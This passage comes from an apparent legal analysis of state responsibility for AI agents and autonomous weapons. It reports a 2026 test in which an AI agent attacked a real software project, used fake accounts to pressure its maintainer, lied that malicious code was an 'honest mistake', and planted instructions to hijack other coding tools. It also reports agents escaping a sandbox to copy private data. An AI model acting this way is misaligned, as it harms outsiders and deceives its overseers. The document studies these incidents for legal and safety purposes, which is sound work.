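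The Tuesday report makes the neighbour's case much easier. Without it, the neighbour would have to prove that the government knew or should have known, and Corfu Channel would help only a little. The judges inferred Albania's knowledge from its constant watch over the strait, not from the location of the mines. Few governments watch the traffic of private data centres that closely, and the records of what an agent did usually belong to the company. If the government did monitor that traffic, experts could run a test like the one with the motor vessel, replaying the agent's searches to see whether the monitors would have noticed them.

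If only actual knowledge counts, a state that monitors nothing is less likely to be held responsible than one that monitors a good deal, so governments have some reason not to look. The words "should normally have learned" in the Srebrenica judgment reduce that advantage, as does the duty in the climate opinion to seek out information about risks. But those statements concern genocide and the environment, and a court would have to extend them to AI agents.

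Capacity is easier to establish. A government can usually order a company on its territory to switch something off, and if it has done so before, the neighbour can cite that record, as the United States cited Iran's. Capacity would be harder to establish if the insurer had rented servers in a third country. The home state could still give orders to the insurer, while the third country could disconnect the machines, and each might owe its own duty of care.

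Even a successful claim would not cover all the exporters' losses. If the government had sensible rules and acted within an hour of the report, it would owe nothing, although the exporters had lost a night's business. If it delayed until Thursday, it would owe only for the losses the delay caused, and the neighbour would have to show that an earlier order would have stopped the copies. If a ministry had run the agent in its official capacity, however, Article 7 would attribute the whole flood to the state, from the first search.

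The exporters would also depend on their own government to bring the claim. Under the general law of state responsibility, private persons can sue a foreign state before an international court only if a particular treaty gives them that right. For Monday night's losses, they would have to turn to the insurer under whatever domestic law applies.

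## Autonomous weapons: can a machine's act be an act of the state?

A ministry whose own AI agent flooded the export registry would be responsible for the flood only if the agent's actions counted as the ministry's conduct. Lawyers have debated this mainly in relation to autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The difficulty is that the International Law Commission's commentary to Article 2 requires "some action or omission by a human being or group" behind every act of a state. The Articles themselves refer to persons, groups and entities, but never to machines.

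Suppose an army sends an armed drone over a valley for six hours with orders to destroy only rocket launchers. The drone's software can revise its own targeting rules as it gathers data. It detects that lorries often supply the launchers, adds lorries to its list of targets, and destroys one that is carrying irrigation pipes, killing the two farmers inside. No soldier chose to target that lorry, or lorries in general, and nobody was watching the drone's camera.

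### The weapon as a tool

On the simplest view, the drone is a weapon, and the soldiers who launched it carried out the attack. Soldiers are part of a state organ, so the attack is the state's act under Article 4, whatever weapon they used. A person's decision to launch the drone satisfies the requirement of a human act.

Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, defends this view at length. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

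1. A state cannot physically do anything, so the law has to decide whose conduct counts as the state's.
2. The law chooses people because they are performing a function of the state. It does not ask whether they caused a breach.
3. Soldiers who launch an attack are performing a function of the state.
4. The attack is therefore the state's act, even if a fault in the software determined what the weapon hit.

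Gaeta's argument depends mostly on the second step. She relies on Ago, who wrote as the Commission's rapporteur that attribution had nothing to do with natural causality, and on a similar statement in the Commission's later commentary. She also draws a parallel with criminal law. In the war crime of attacking civilians, the criminal act is directing the attack, and the presence of civilians is a separate circumstance. If a weapon fails and hits civilians, the failure may affect whether the person who launched it is guilty, but that person still carried out the attack.

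Haataja reaches a similar conclusion about software in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and Attribution in the Law of State Responsibility*. One of his examples is Mayhem, a program that won a 2016 contest run by DARPA, an American defence research agency. The competing programs had to repair flaws in their own software and exploit flaws in their rivals', with no human help once the contest had begun. Mayhem's choices about which flaws to repair often surprised its developers. In Haataja's view, autonomy changes the relationship between people and software but does not end it. He still calls such programs tools, because people set the goal and wrote the code for pursuing it.

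The tool view fits the drone well because the rules of war regulate attacks, and launching the drone began one. It fits less well where a rule imposes a duty on a particular person. The law of the sea obliges states to require the master of a ship to help people in distress, and Gaeta notes a debate about whether that duty applies to an autonomous ship with no master on board. The view also works only if somebody started the attack. If the drone had taken off from its hangar without an order, no soldier would have attacked anyone, and the farmers' families would have to rely on an earlier decision, such as keeping it armed.

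Neither problem arises for the customs ministry's agent. An official gave it the task, and the duty to respect a neighbour's sovereignty falls on the state rather than on a particular official. On the tool view, the forbidden login is therefore the ministry's act.

### Which human decision?

Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, agrees that the state must answer for today's military AI, but she asks for more than Gaeta does. She argues that some human conduct must have caused or helped to cause the breach. The person closest to the machine may have had little influence on the result, so she looks for the relevant decision in different places:

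| System | Whose conduct links the breach to the state |
|---|---|
| A vision aid for an operator who can also see the scene | The operator's |
| An air-defence system that fires automatically at incoming threats | That of the people who decided to deploy it and set its limits |
| Software that recommends targets for an operator to approve | The operator's, or that of the people who adopted the system if the operator cannot really judge its advice |
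| A future system that develops beyond human control | Perhaps nobody's |

In the fourth and last case, Boutin thinks the link with human conduct may be "too vague and weak". She suggests that the system could then count as an agent acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, so Article 8 would apply, and Article 7 might cover its excesses. She dislikes this solution because it treats a machine as something like a person. She concludes that there is no gap in state responsibility for military AI, so Rohit Gupta's Verfassungsblog post *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024) overstates her position when it says that she absolves the state in this case.

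The drone falls somewhere between the air-defence system and the future system. People chose the valley and the hours, but the software changed the kind of target. Boutin would probably focus on the officers who approved a weapon that can change its own rules.

Gaeta objects that if deciding to deploy an air-defence system is enough of a cause, deciding to deploy a fully autonomous weapon should be too. And if causation is that easy to establish, it adds nothing to the test. This seems right about the fourth case. It is less clear that the Commission's commentary excludes causation altogether. The Commission wrote only that attribution does not rest on "the mere recognition of a link of factual causality", so causation is not sufficient, but there is some room to argue that it is necessary. Both approaches give the same answer for the drone.

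### The weapon as an agent of the state

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, accepts that the tool view describes current law. Her proposal concerns fully autonomous weapons, which she defines as lethal systems based on machine learning that can change their own rules of operation beyond a predetermined framework. None existed when she wrote, but the drone in our example would qualify.

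She is concerned about fairness to the commander. If the state is responsible only because the commander wrongly used the weapon, establishing the state's responsibility means accusing the commander, who could face disciplinary or criminal charges. But if the drone had passed its legal review and the commander used it in conditions just like those of its tests, the commander may have done nothing that deserves punishment.

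Pacholska would therefore treat the weapon as an agent of the state and apply the rules for state organs to it. The word "agent" does not appear in the Articles, but it is common in the commentary. In an advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice defined an agent of the United Nations as, in short, "any person through whom it acts". She thinks nothing in that definition would prevent applying it to objects. The word "person" and the Commission's reference to human beings both seem to be obstacles, and she says openly that she is proposing new law. She does not want to give machines rights or moral standing. She also suggests studying whether strict liability for animals, which exists in many domestic legal systems, could support a general principle about the things a state owns.

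On this approach, the drone's strike is the state's act even if no soldier did anything wrong. The order to attack only launchers makes no difference under Article 7. The exception for private acts would hardly ever apply, since a drone has no private purposes. A hijacked drone would be the hardest case, though if the enemy had taken control, it would be more natural to treat the drone as the enemy's.

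Fairness to the commander probably does not require a new category. Gaeta points out that the rules on attacks bind the parties to a conflict directly. A court could hold that the state launched an attack that broke the rules without finding the commander at fault, much as Mexico was held responsible in Youmans for soldiers who had disobeyed the mayor. Pacholska's proposal would be more useful where no human act fits the rule, as with the drone that takes off by itself.

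### The weapon as an entity

A related argument relies on the wording of Article 4 of the Articles, under which an organ includes any "person or entity" that has that status in the state's internal law. According to a Verfassungsblog post, Jaemin Lee, whose *Artificial Intelligence and International Law* appeared in 2022, argues that "entity" or "organ" could cover an AI system to which a state has delegated authority. Haataja supports this reading, according to the same post.

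Gupta rejects Lee's reading of "entity" because the Articles use such words to cover the people behind an institution. Boutin also notes that the entities the Commission had in mind consist of human beings. A ministry or a state-owned company, for example, acts through its staff. The wording alone therefore gives Lee's reading little support, unless one thinks that the meaning of "entity" should develop with technology.

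The reading also has a practical weakness. The drone would be an organ if the state's law gave it that status, so a state could try to avoid responsibility by not passing such a law. The farmers' families would then have to argue that the drone was an organ in fact, as Bosnia argued about the Bosnian Serb army. They might do better than Bosnia, given how completely a drone depends on its army, but they wouldn't need to make this argument if the drone were treated as a tool.

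Haataja also considers what would happen if states gave software some degree of legal personality, so that it could hold its own rights and duties. A government might then say that the software itself was responsible for the attack. Haataja concludes that the link between the software and the people who created it would still be enough to attribute its conduct to the state.

### No control, no attribution

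Some writers have denied that a state answers for a fully autonomous machine. Pacholska cites J.-G. Castel and Matthew Castel (2016) for the view that such a machine's conduct can be the state's only if the state has direct and effective control over it. In a passage that Verfassungsblog quotes, Lee says more cautiously that state responsibility for AI depends on "the final conclusion of this question of the nature of AI". He argues that systems may eventually exceed human control so far that it would be problematic to hold a creator or owner responsible for acts they neither knew about nor controlled.

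If the Castels are right, the strike on the lorry is legally nobody's act. The army could not have stopped the drone from adding lorries to its targets, because nobody knew it had done so. The state might still answer for its own earlier failures, such as careless testing.

This view takes a requirement of control from the rules about outsiders and wrongly applies it to the state's own forces. A state answers for its soldiers because they are its soldiers, and a claimant does not have to show that anyone controlled them when they fired. It would be odd to require more control over a drone than over the soldier who launched it. The view also gives armies a reason to supervise their drones less, since closer supervision would make them answer for more of the drones' strikes. Gaeta similarly fears that states, which already disclose little about their military operations, would blame prohibited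 attacks on software that nobody can explain.

Lee's doubts have more force for a system that has little remaining connection with any state, such as a program that an army released years ago and that has since copied itself onto computers around the world and changed its own goals. Gupta accepts that a system's connection with a state may one day be questionable in this way, but he thinks that time has not come yet. In the drone case, the army had launched the weapon that same day to carry out one of the army's own tasks.

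### The order to attack only launchers

The choice between these views matters most when the machine does something its deployer had forbidden:

| How the law treats the drone | Is the strike the state's act? | Effect of the order on attribution |
|---|---|---|
| As a tool | Yes, because soldiers launched the attack | None: the breach of the order is a malfunction |
| As an agent with the position of an organ | Yes, if states accept Pacholska's proposal | None, under Article 7 |
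| As an entity with official status or powers | Yes, if the law gave it that status or those powers | None, under Article 7 |
| As an agent outside the state's ranks | Only if the requirements of Article 8 are met | Possibly decisive |
| As a machine beyond anyone's control | No | None |

The fourth row is less favourable to the victims than Boutin seems to assume. She thinks Article 8 would solve the problem of attribution for any AI system that acts on the state's behalf, and that Article 7 could help. Gaeta replies that Article 7 does not extend to those whose conduct is attributable only under Article 8. Attribution would then depend on whether the army had effective control of the operation, which is doubtful if nobody was watching. Without effective control, the state would answer only if destroying the lorry was incidental to the mission. The strike was aimed at stopping the rockets,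 so it is incidental on a broad reading, but not on a narrow one, because the drone could have attacked the launchers instead of the lorries.

If the law treated a state's own machines as outsiders, an army would be responsible for a simple missile that went astray but might escape responsibility for a more sophisticated weapon because the weapon had made a choice. That strange result is a good reason to reject this approach.

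Under the tool view, the control tests still apply, but only to people. If a private security firm had launched the drone at the army's request, the attack would be the firm's act, and the families would have to show that the firm was acting on the army's instructions or under its effective control.

### Responsibility before the first flight

A state can also break the law before it uses a weapon. Boutin argues that states must build their international obligations into military AI from the start, an approach she calls compliance by design. Attributing these early acts to the state raises few problems, because officials order the research or sign the contract. A state can breach an obligation even if no one is hurt and nothing is damaged.

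Boutin finds the obligations in existing law. The Geneva Conventions require states to respect humanitarian law, which regulates the conduct of war, and to ensure that others respect it. Human rights treaties require states to protect people within their jurisdiction. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Boutin infers from these rules that a state must test what it buys and question the supplier, and that commercial secrecy does not excuse ignorance. If a system cannot comply with the law, the state must stop developing it or change the design so that people are sufficiently involved.

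Suppose the manufacturer refused to tell the ministry how the drone revised its targeting rules, and the ministry bought it anyway without testing it. If the state is a party to the Protocol, it probably breached Article 36 before the drone flew. That breach would help the families if the tool view failed, but they would have to prove what happened inside the ministry and that proper tests would have prevented the strike.

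A careful review may not be enough for a weapon that keeps changing. Tattersall and Copeland explain in *Reviewing Autonomous Cyber Capabilities*, in the same volume as Haataja's chapter, that reviewers of an ordinary weapon presume soldiers will use it lawfully. Reviewers cannot presume this when software does part of the targeting, so they must also ask whether the software can follow the targeting rules. Software that rewrites itself might need another review each time, as if it were a new weapon. Tattersall and Copeland therefore recommend that each review state when the next one is due and what would trigger it. For our drone, adding lorries to its targets would be an obvious trigger, but the review would have to happen mid-flight unless the software waited for approval.

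### Can a mistaken strike be lawful?

Even if the strike on the lorry is the state's act, it is wrongful only if it breaks a rule, in this case the principle of distinction, which allows armies to attack fighters and military objects but not civilians. Lawyers disagree about whether an army that attacks civilians through an honest and reasonable mistake breaks this rule.

To illustrate the problem, Pacholska imagines a military base with a gun system that identifies approaching attackers. One night, villagers carrying machetes flee from an armed group towards the base, and the system marks them as a threat. The villagers do not respond to lights and warnings. The commander asks human sentries to check. They confirm that the group looks hostile, and the commander orders the system to fire. If no other precaution was feasible, Pacholska thinks it defensible to say that the state broke no rule.

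Some legal authority supports her on this. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but found no evidence that Eritrea had intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017 the English High Court said that the principle of distinction "prohibits intentional attacks against civilians". Under New Zealand's military manual, a commander's decision is not unlawful if a place honestly believed to be a military target turns out to be civilian.

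By contrast, Gaeta holds that reasonable mistakes do not excuse breaches of many of these rules, including the prohibition on attacking civilians. The treaty text supports her, because it mentions intent in the definition of the crime but not in the basic prohibition. The precedents for the lenient view are also weak. The High Court was dealing with arms exports, and its remark may not have been necessary to its decision. The Claims Commission gave deliberate targeting as only one example of an unlawful attack and indiscriminate attacks as another. The issue remains open and long predates AI weapons.

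AI makes it harder to say whose mistake matters. The drone had no honest belief about the lorry. The commander had no belief about it either, but wrongly believed that the drone would attack only launchers. A law that excuses a reasonable mistake about a target may not excuse a reasonable mistake about a machine that picks targets. In a second version of Pacholska's example, the gun system fires at the villagers without anyone's approval, and she concludes that the state broke the rule because nobody did everything feasible to verify the target. The same would be true of the drone if an officer could have checked its camera before each strike. If jamming made that impossible, the question is whether the army should have launched the drone.

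The tool view therefore helps the victims with attribution but gives the state an argument about breach. If the drone's departure from its instructions is a malfunction, the state will say that accidents with weapons are not violations. Pacholska notes that lawyers have traditionally not regarded harm from a technical error as a breach of humanitarian law. But she warns against treating every failure of military AI as a technical error, and she distinguishes simple mechanical faults from design failures. If a drone built to revise its own rules does so and then attacks something new, the error looks more like a design failure than a mechanical fault such as a jammed gun. Force majeure is unlikely to help the state either, since Gaeta thinks its conditions would be hard to meet.

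### How much care is enough?

If some mistakes are lawful, a court needs a standard for deciding which ones. One possibility is strict liability, under which the state pays for the farmers' deaths no matter how careful it was. Special treaty rules already make states answerable for damage caused by their space objects. Boutin thinks states should discuss strict liability for military AI because the technology is unpredictable, but says it would require new rules.

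Under a standard of reasonable care, the state would not be responsible if it acted in good faith and as a sensible army would have with the same information. It would presumably need adequate training data, realistic tests and protection against hackers. A stricter version might also require the army to have specialists attack the software and to test the drone against other autonomous machines before its first mission. An army that met such a standard would have had a good chance of finding our drone's fault, since a few weeks of realistic exercises with ordinary traffic would probably have shown that the drone was adding lorries to its targets.

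A state cannot be careless about a danger that nobody could foresee, so whether unpredictability excuses it depends on how broadly one describes the danger. It was easy to foresee that a weapon able to change its own targeting rules might one day attack the wrong kind of thing, even though nobody could have foreseen that the drone would destroy this lorry. Marques, who writes about AI in cyber operations, takes the broader view and asks what was reasonably foreseeable when the state deployed the system. He argues that a state which skips adequate testing or supervision should answer for harm from predictable system behaviour and from known forms of attack, such as corrupting the data from which a system learns. Only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the link between the state's failure and the harm.

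His approach is sensible as a standard of care, though he goes further than the Articles in treating foreseeability as part of state responsibility in general. But if a general risk of surprises is enough to make an accident foreseeable, almost any accident with a learning system was foreseeable, and reasonable care comes close to strict liability. To avoid this, a court would have to decide how much unpredictability an army may accept. Tattersall and Copeland would let states set their own levels of statistical confidence according to the risk they are willing to take, a choice in which the farmers had no part.

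The standard should become more demanding with experience. Once the drone has hit the first lorry, the army knows what it can do, and every drone with the same software may have the same fault. If the army sends out the rest of the fleet the next morning without a correction, it can hardly call the second strike a reasonable mistake. Gaeta thinks that using a weapon which has already hit unintended targets could amount to criminal intent.

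### What states have said at the United Nations

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. At an informal meeting in 2015, Poland said that a state should always be accountable for what it does, especially for the use of weapons it has entrusted to its armed forces. In 2017 the United States told the treaty's expert group that the commander is always responsible for authorising the release of a weapon in accordance with humanitarian law. Both statements fit the tool view, although Poland emphasised the state and the United States emphasised the commander.

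The expert group produced eleven guiding principles in 2019, but its members could not agree on how to define lethal autonomous weapons or "autonomy". Its 2022 report says that a state is responsible for all of its internationally wrongful acts, including any that may involve such weapons. It adds that the humans responsible for planning and conducting attacks must comply with humanitarian law. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), a humanitarian journal, stated the principle in similar terms for AI generally and cited the group's 2017 report.

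This wording confirms that a state answers for its wrongful acts, which nobody disputes, but leaves open when a strike that no person chose is the state's act and when a mistake makes it wrongful. The sentence about humans who plan attacks gives some support to the tool view. So does a text from a 2024 summit on military AI, held outside the treaty talks, which states that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". Pacholska could accept that statement too, since under her proposal the state would answer for the drone, which would bear no responsibility itself.

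## The UK AI Security Institute test of July 2026: an agent run by a government body

During a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, an AI agent attacked a real software project and tried to deceive the person who ran it. AISI is a government body that measures what advanced AI models can do, and the model it was testing was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Nobody at AISI had chosen the target. AISI, the deployer, published its account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on 23 October 2026. Anthropic, the developer, published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* the same day.

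### Instructions, access and monitoring

The test was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent must break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data called the flag. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times on two such networks. Forty-three of the runs used Mythos 5.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's full study, reproduces the standing instructions. These told the model that it was a cybersecurity expert in a competition, that it could install any software it needed, and that it should not give up if its first approach failed. The task listed a few off-limits parts of the network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, nobody told the agent to leave the open internet alone or to avoid manipulating people. It had not been clear to the institute that models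 with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as people intend, needed such instructions.

Some of the instructions also mistakenly barred the agent from the network it needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with these flawed instructions. The agent plainly disobeyed in those seven runs, but it did so inside the exercise. The mistake does not fully explain its actions outside the exercise, because the agent also targeted real people in some runs where its instructions were correct.

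The institute had connected the agents to the internet, partly so that they could download tools and partly to match what a capable human attacker could do. It had also switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. The agent therefore used a connection that the institute had given it and did not break out of its secure environment.

No system monitored the agents' behaviour as they worked. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and the institute's general security monitoring flagged suspicious traffic on the morning of 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

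### The attack on the software project

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for software the simulated network might be using. It chose a project whose maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, had nothing to do with the test. The agent submitted a change containing malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the agent called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to add the code again. The maintainer refused it. XenoSpectrum reports that the run ended only when the agent reached its limit on how much text it could process.

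Anthropic counts nine runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. One run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also did so. The institute found that the actions caused no real-world harm, although some had limited effects outside the test. It also conceded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

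The institute's basic explanation is that the agent was trying to complete its task. Of the four kinds of excess, the attack looks most like the use of means the deployer had not considered. Mythos 5 may also have misread the task, since it repeatedly described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise.

### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether that description explained the attack. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary so that it can keep working. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to sixteen clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person, that the internet connection was live and that the target lay outside the authorised scope. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program generated realistic responses, so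 that nothing reached the internet. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to sixteen. Separately, they asked the model directly whether the attack would harm a real person.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all sixteen, it continued the attack or its preparations in every replay. The researchers then added a section ordering it not to attack, and it continued in only three of 25 replays.

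So the model was not restrained by information about the target, but it was by an order most of the time. These results call for caution because the edited summaries still listed the attack among the next steps, and the model may have been following a plan that looked settled. A deployer would also normally put such an order in the original instructions, where it might work better or worse.

The researchers suspect what they call motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, but the researchers found no clearly invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was real. For instance, it inferred from a file written for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants.

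To see whether other models behaved in the same way, the researchers also built 100 simulated challenges and ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on them:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harm or scope |
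| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harm or scope |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harm or scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harm or scope |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harm or scope |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, and Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replays either. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, while the institute cannot rule out that the newer models held back because they recognised that they were being tested. The possibility of a test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in those of the later Anthropic models. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than its predecessors. But in 89% of its runs, its output described the results it was receiving as fabricated, so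 its attack rate is a poor guide to what it would do on a live network.

### The institute as a state organ

No court has ruled on the incident, and the legal conclusions that follow are inferences from the Articles on State Responsibility.

The institute is part of a ministry, so it is a state organ under Article 4, even though a private laboratory could run the same test. The institute's page for the study by Järviniemi and colleagues describes it as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, also treats it as the department's. The Record calls it a "government-owned research body", a less specific description that could also fit a separate company outside the state's organs.

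The answer would be less certain if the government turned the institute into a company with statutory powers to test models. Article 5 would then cover only its use of those powers. A claimant would have to show that the company ran the challenge as part of its official testing and not as other work, such as research for a paying client.

### A tool, or an agent that exceeded its instructions

If the agent was a tool, the act counts as that of the staff who ran the test. The British government might object that its staff had attacked nobody. Launching a drone to destroy targets begins an attack, but the institute's staff had started an exercise on a simulated network, and no human decided to approach the maintainer.

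That objection is probably too weak. If an army fires an unarmed missile on its own test range and the missile lands in a neighbouring country, the flight is still the state's act. The soldiers, like the institute's staff, attacked nobody, but they were doing the state's work when they launched it. The institute's staff gave the agent a goal, a computer and a live connection, and the agent used the computer and the connection to pursue that goal.

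If the agent is instead treated as an agent of the state in its own right, Article 7 applies to it directly. This would extend Pacholska's proposal from lethal weapons to office software. The closest human case might be a police officer on a training exercise who mistakes a passer-by for an actor playing a suspect and handcuffs him. The officer has gone beyond the exercise, but he is on duty and using police equipment, so the arrest is the state's act.

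Apparent authority fits the incident badly, because the agent used invented identities and the maintainer had no reason to suspect a connection with the British government. The other ground in Caire, the use of means that belong to the official position, fits much better. The institute could have the filters switched off because developers treat it as a trusted tester. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers the model only through an invitation-only programme, so ordinary customers could not buy it. Concealment does not usually free a state from responsibility either. A state still answers for what an undercover police officer does on the job, even though he has no visible authority.

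Either way, the United Kingdom could not defend itself by saying that the model had disobeyed. The attack on the maintainer broke no express order, so there was little disobedience to cite. The defence would also fail if the institute had forbidden all contact with outsiders and the agent had ignored the ban, as it did in three of the 25 replays. The mayor's order likewise made no difference to the outcome in Youmans.

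### Can a machine act in a private capacity?

The exception for private acts suits officers because they have private lives. An AI agent, like the drone, does not, so at first sight the exception can never apply to it.

One objection is that training can give a model aims that nobody intended. An agent might use the institute's computers to earn money and rent a server to keep a copy of itself on. That would not serve the institute's purposes, and it looks rather like an officer robbing people for himself. Nothing like this appears in the evidence from July. Järviniemi and colleagues think the bias in the model's reasoning probably came from a drive to complete assigned tasks, although they say this is hard to analyse.

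Even a selfish aim would probably not make the agent's act private. The officers in Caire also had a selfish motive, but their acts were attributed to the state because they used the means their rank gave them. An agent running on a ministry's computers, with the ministry's passwords, uses the ministry's means for everything it does. Its acts are therefore more likely to become private because it has stopped using those means than because its motive is strange. If a copy of the agent were still running on a stranger's server a year after the ministry had closed the project, the copy's acts would be much harder to attribute to the state. The ministry would still have to answer for letting the copy escape if it had failed to take reasonable care.

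This gives a state wider responsibility for its agents than for its staff, which seems fair. A violent constable might have hit his neighbour whether or not the state employed him, but the agent would have done nothing if the state had not started it.

### Hijacking as the limit

For machines, the harder boundary is hijacking by an outsider. The institute's agent was not hijacked, but suppose that a criminal had planted hidden instructions in a project that the agent was reading. How far the criminal's act displaces the state's probably depends on how much control he obtained:

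| What the outsider does | Who is probably responsible for the harm |
|---|---|
| Plants false information that makes the agent pick a different victim while it still looks for the flag | The state, as with an officer who acts on a false tip |
| Replaces the goal, so that the agent serves the criminal but still runs on the institute's machines | Arguably the state, together with the criminal |
| Takes over the machines and passwords and locks the staff out | The criminal, although the state may answer for poor security |

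In the first case, the agent has been misled but is still doing the state's work. The last case resembles the theft of a police car, where the thief's driving would not be considered an act of the police even if an officer had left the keys in the ignition.

The middle case is the difficult one. One argument for holding the state responsible is that Article 7 covers the acts of a bribed official, whose case is similar. This argument is stronger if staff could still have stopped the run and were not watching it. But a bribed official chooses to betray his employer, and that choice is in some sense a misuse of his office. An agent that cannot tell an order from other text makes no such choice, and the criminal uses it much as a thief uses a car.

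The state should probably remain responsible for a hijacked agent as long as its staff could have ended the run. A victim can see which machine attacked him but can rarely find out who last gave it instructions. If hijacking were a complete defence to attribution, a state could claim it after every incident, and it would hold most of the evidence. This conclusion goes further than the Articles, which do not mention the problem.

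AISI reports that in July its agent tried to hijack other people's AI coding tools by planting instructions for them to follow. If a foreign ministry's coding tool had obeyed and damaged the ministry's own files, the British agent's act would have caused the damage, and the ministry would have been the victim. If the tool had gone on to damage a third country's systems, that country might have had a claim against both governments. In the same incident, agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left for them. This does not complicate attribution, because the institute had deployed all of them, but it would have if someone else's agent had used the accounts.

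### Did the United Kingdom breach an obligation?

Even if the attack was the United Kingdom's act, a claim would probably fail for lack of a breach. Many international obligations forbid a particular result, but here the maintainer refused the code, and XenoSpectrum reports that nobody has confirmed that any system was compromised. The agent did break GitHub's terms of service, but those are a private contract, not an international obligation.

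The most obvious candidate is the duty to respect another state's sovereignty, which the customs example assumed. States disagree about whether this duty is a separate rule for cyber operations. In a 2018 speech Jeremy Wright, then the British Attorney General, said that the United Kingdom recognised no such rule beyond the ban on intervention in another state's affairs. France's armed forces ministry took a much stricter position in 2019, under which a state can violate French sovereignty by penetrating French systems without permission or by causing effects on French territory. There was no breach on the British view, because intervention involves coercing a state over matters that are its own to decide, and an agent looking for a flag did not coerce any government. A claim is conceivable on the French view but weak, because the agent is not confirmed to have penetrated any system, and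 a few fake accounts and messages are a very slight effect.

It is also unclear who could complain. The published study does not identify the maintainer, and if the maintainer lives in Britain, there may be no injured foreign state. Human rights law also protects people from their own government, but a deceptive message that achieved nothing is a weak basis for a claim.

The analysis would change if the maintainer had approved the code and it had then shut down a public hospital abroad. France would probably regard that as a violation of sovereignty. The British government could still argue that no one had tried to coerce the hospital's state, so the dispute would be about what the obligation required. Arguing that the model had misjudged its target would not help the government unless the obligation required intent.

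Under a due diligence obligation, the institute's precautions would matter, and its own account would help the claimant. It admitted that, as models improved, it had been too slow to revisit its decision to allow internet access. The replays suggest that a short prohibition would have stopped most of the attacks. The institute learned this only afterwards, but it would be in a worse position if it repeated the test without one. It has since tightened internet access and begun building real-time monitoring, and iTnews reports that it has scanned around 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour.

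### The state's claim against its supplier

Article 7 governs the deploying state's responsibility to the injured state. If the hospital had closed, its government could have claimed against the United Kingdom without having to find out whether the fault lay in Anthropic's training, the institute's instructions or the missing monitoring. The United Kingdom could not have sent it to Anthropic instead. Whether the British government could then recover its payment from Anthropic would depend on their contract and the domestic law that governs it, not on Article 7.

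The government would have a reasonable argument, because it left out a prohibition partly because it expected alignment training to make one unnecessary, and the developer is responsible for that training. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic itself called the behaviour severe. The claim would be stronger if a developer had known of such behaviour before supplying a model and had not warned the tester.

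The developer's defence looks at least as good. The institute had asked for a model without its usual filters, opened the internet connection, made mistakes in some of the tasks and did not watch the agents closely enough. Its job is to find out what models do under permissive conditions, so it was partly looking for dangerous behaviour. A developer that supplies a model on those terms will probably insist that the tester carries the risk.

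The state would also have trouble proving its case. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusions let it finish a task, but they didn't have enough information about the training to establish this. Like Bedjaoui's foreign claimant, the government would need evidence held by the other side. Anthropic did share findings with the institute after this incident, and selected researchers on both sides could read the full records of the runs. A state that wants to recover its losses would do better to secure access to training records in the contract, before it deploys the agent.

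## OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026: an agent run by a company

In July 2026, AI agents that the American company OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They copied private data, whereas AISI's agent had failed to get its malicious code accepted. OpenAI had trained the models and also set them to work, so it was both developer and deployer.

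### The task and its limits

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a flag. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that the agents worked in a sandbox, a closed environment designed to keep them off the internet. The company had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its public products because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It also intended each agent to work alone.

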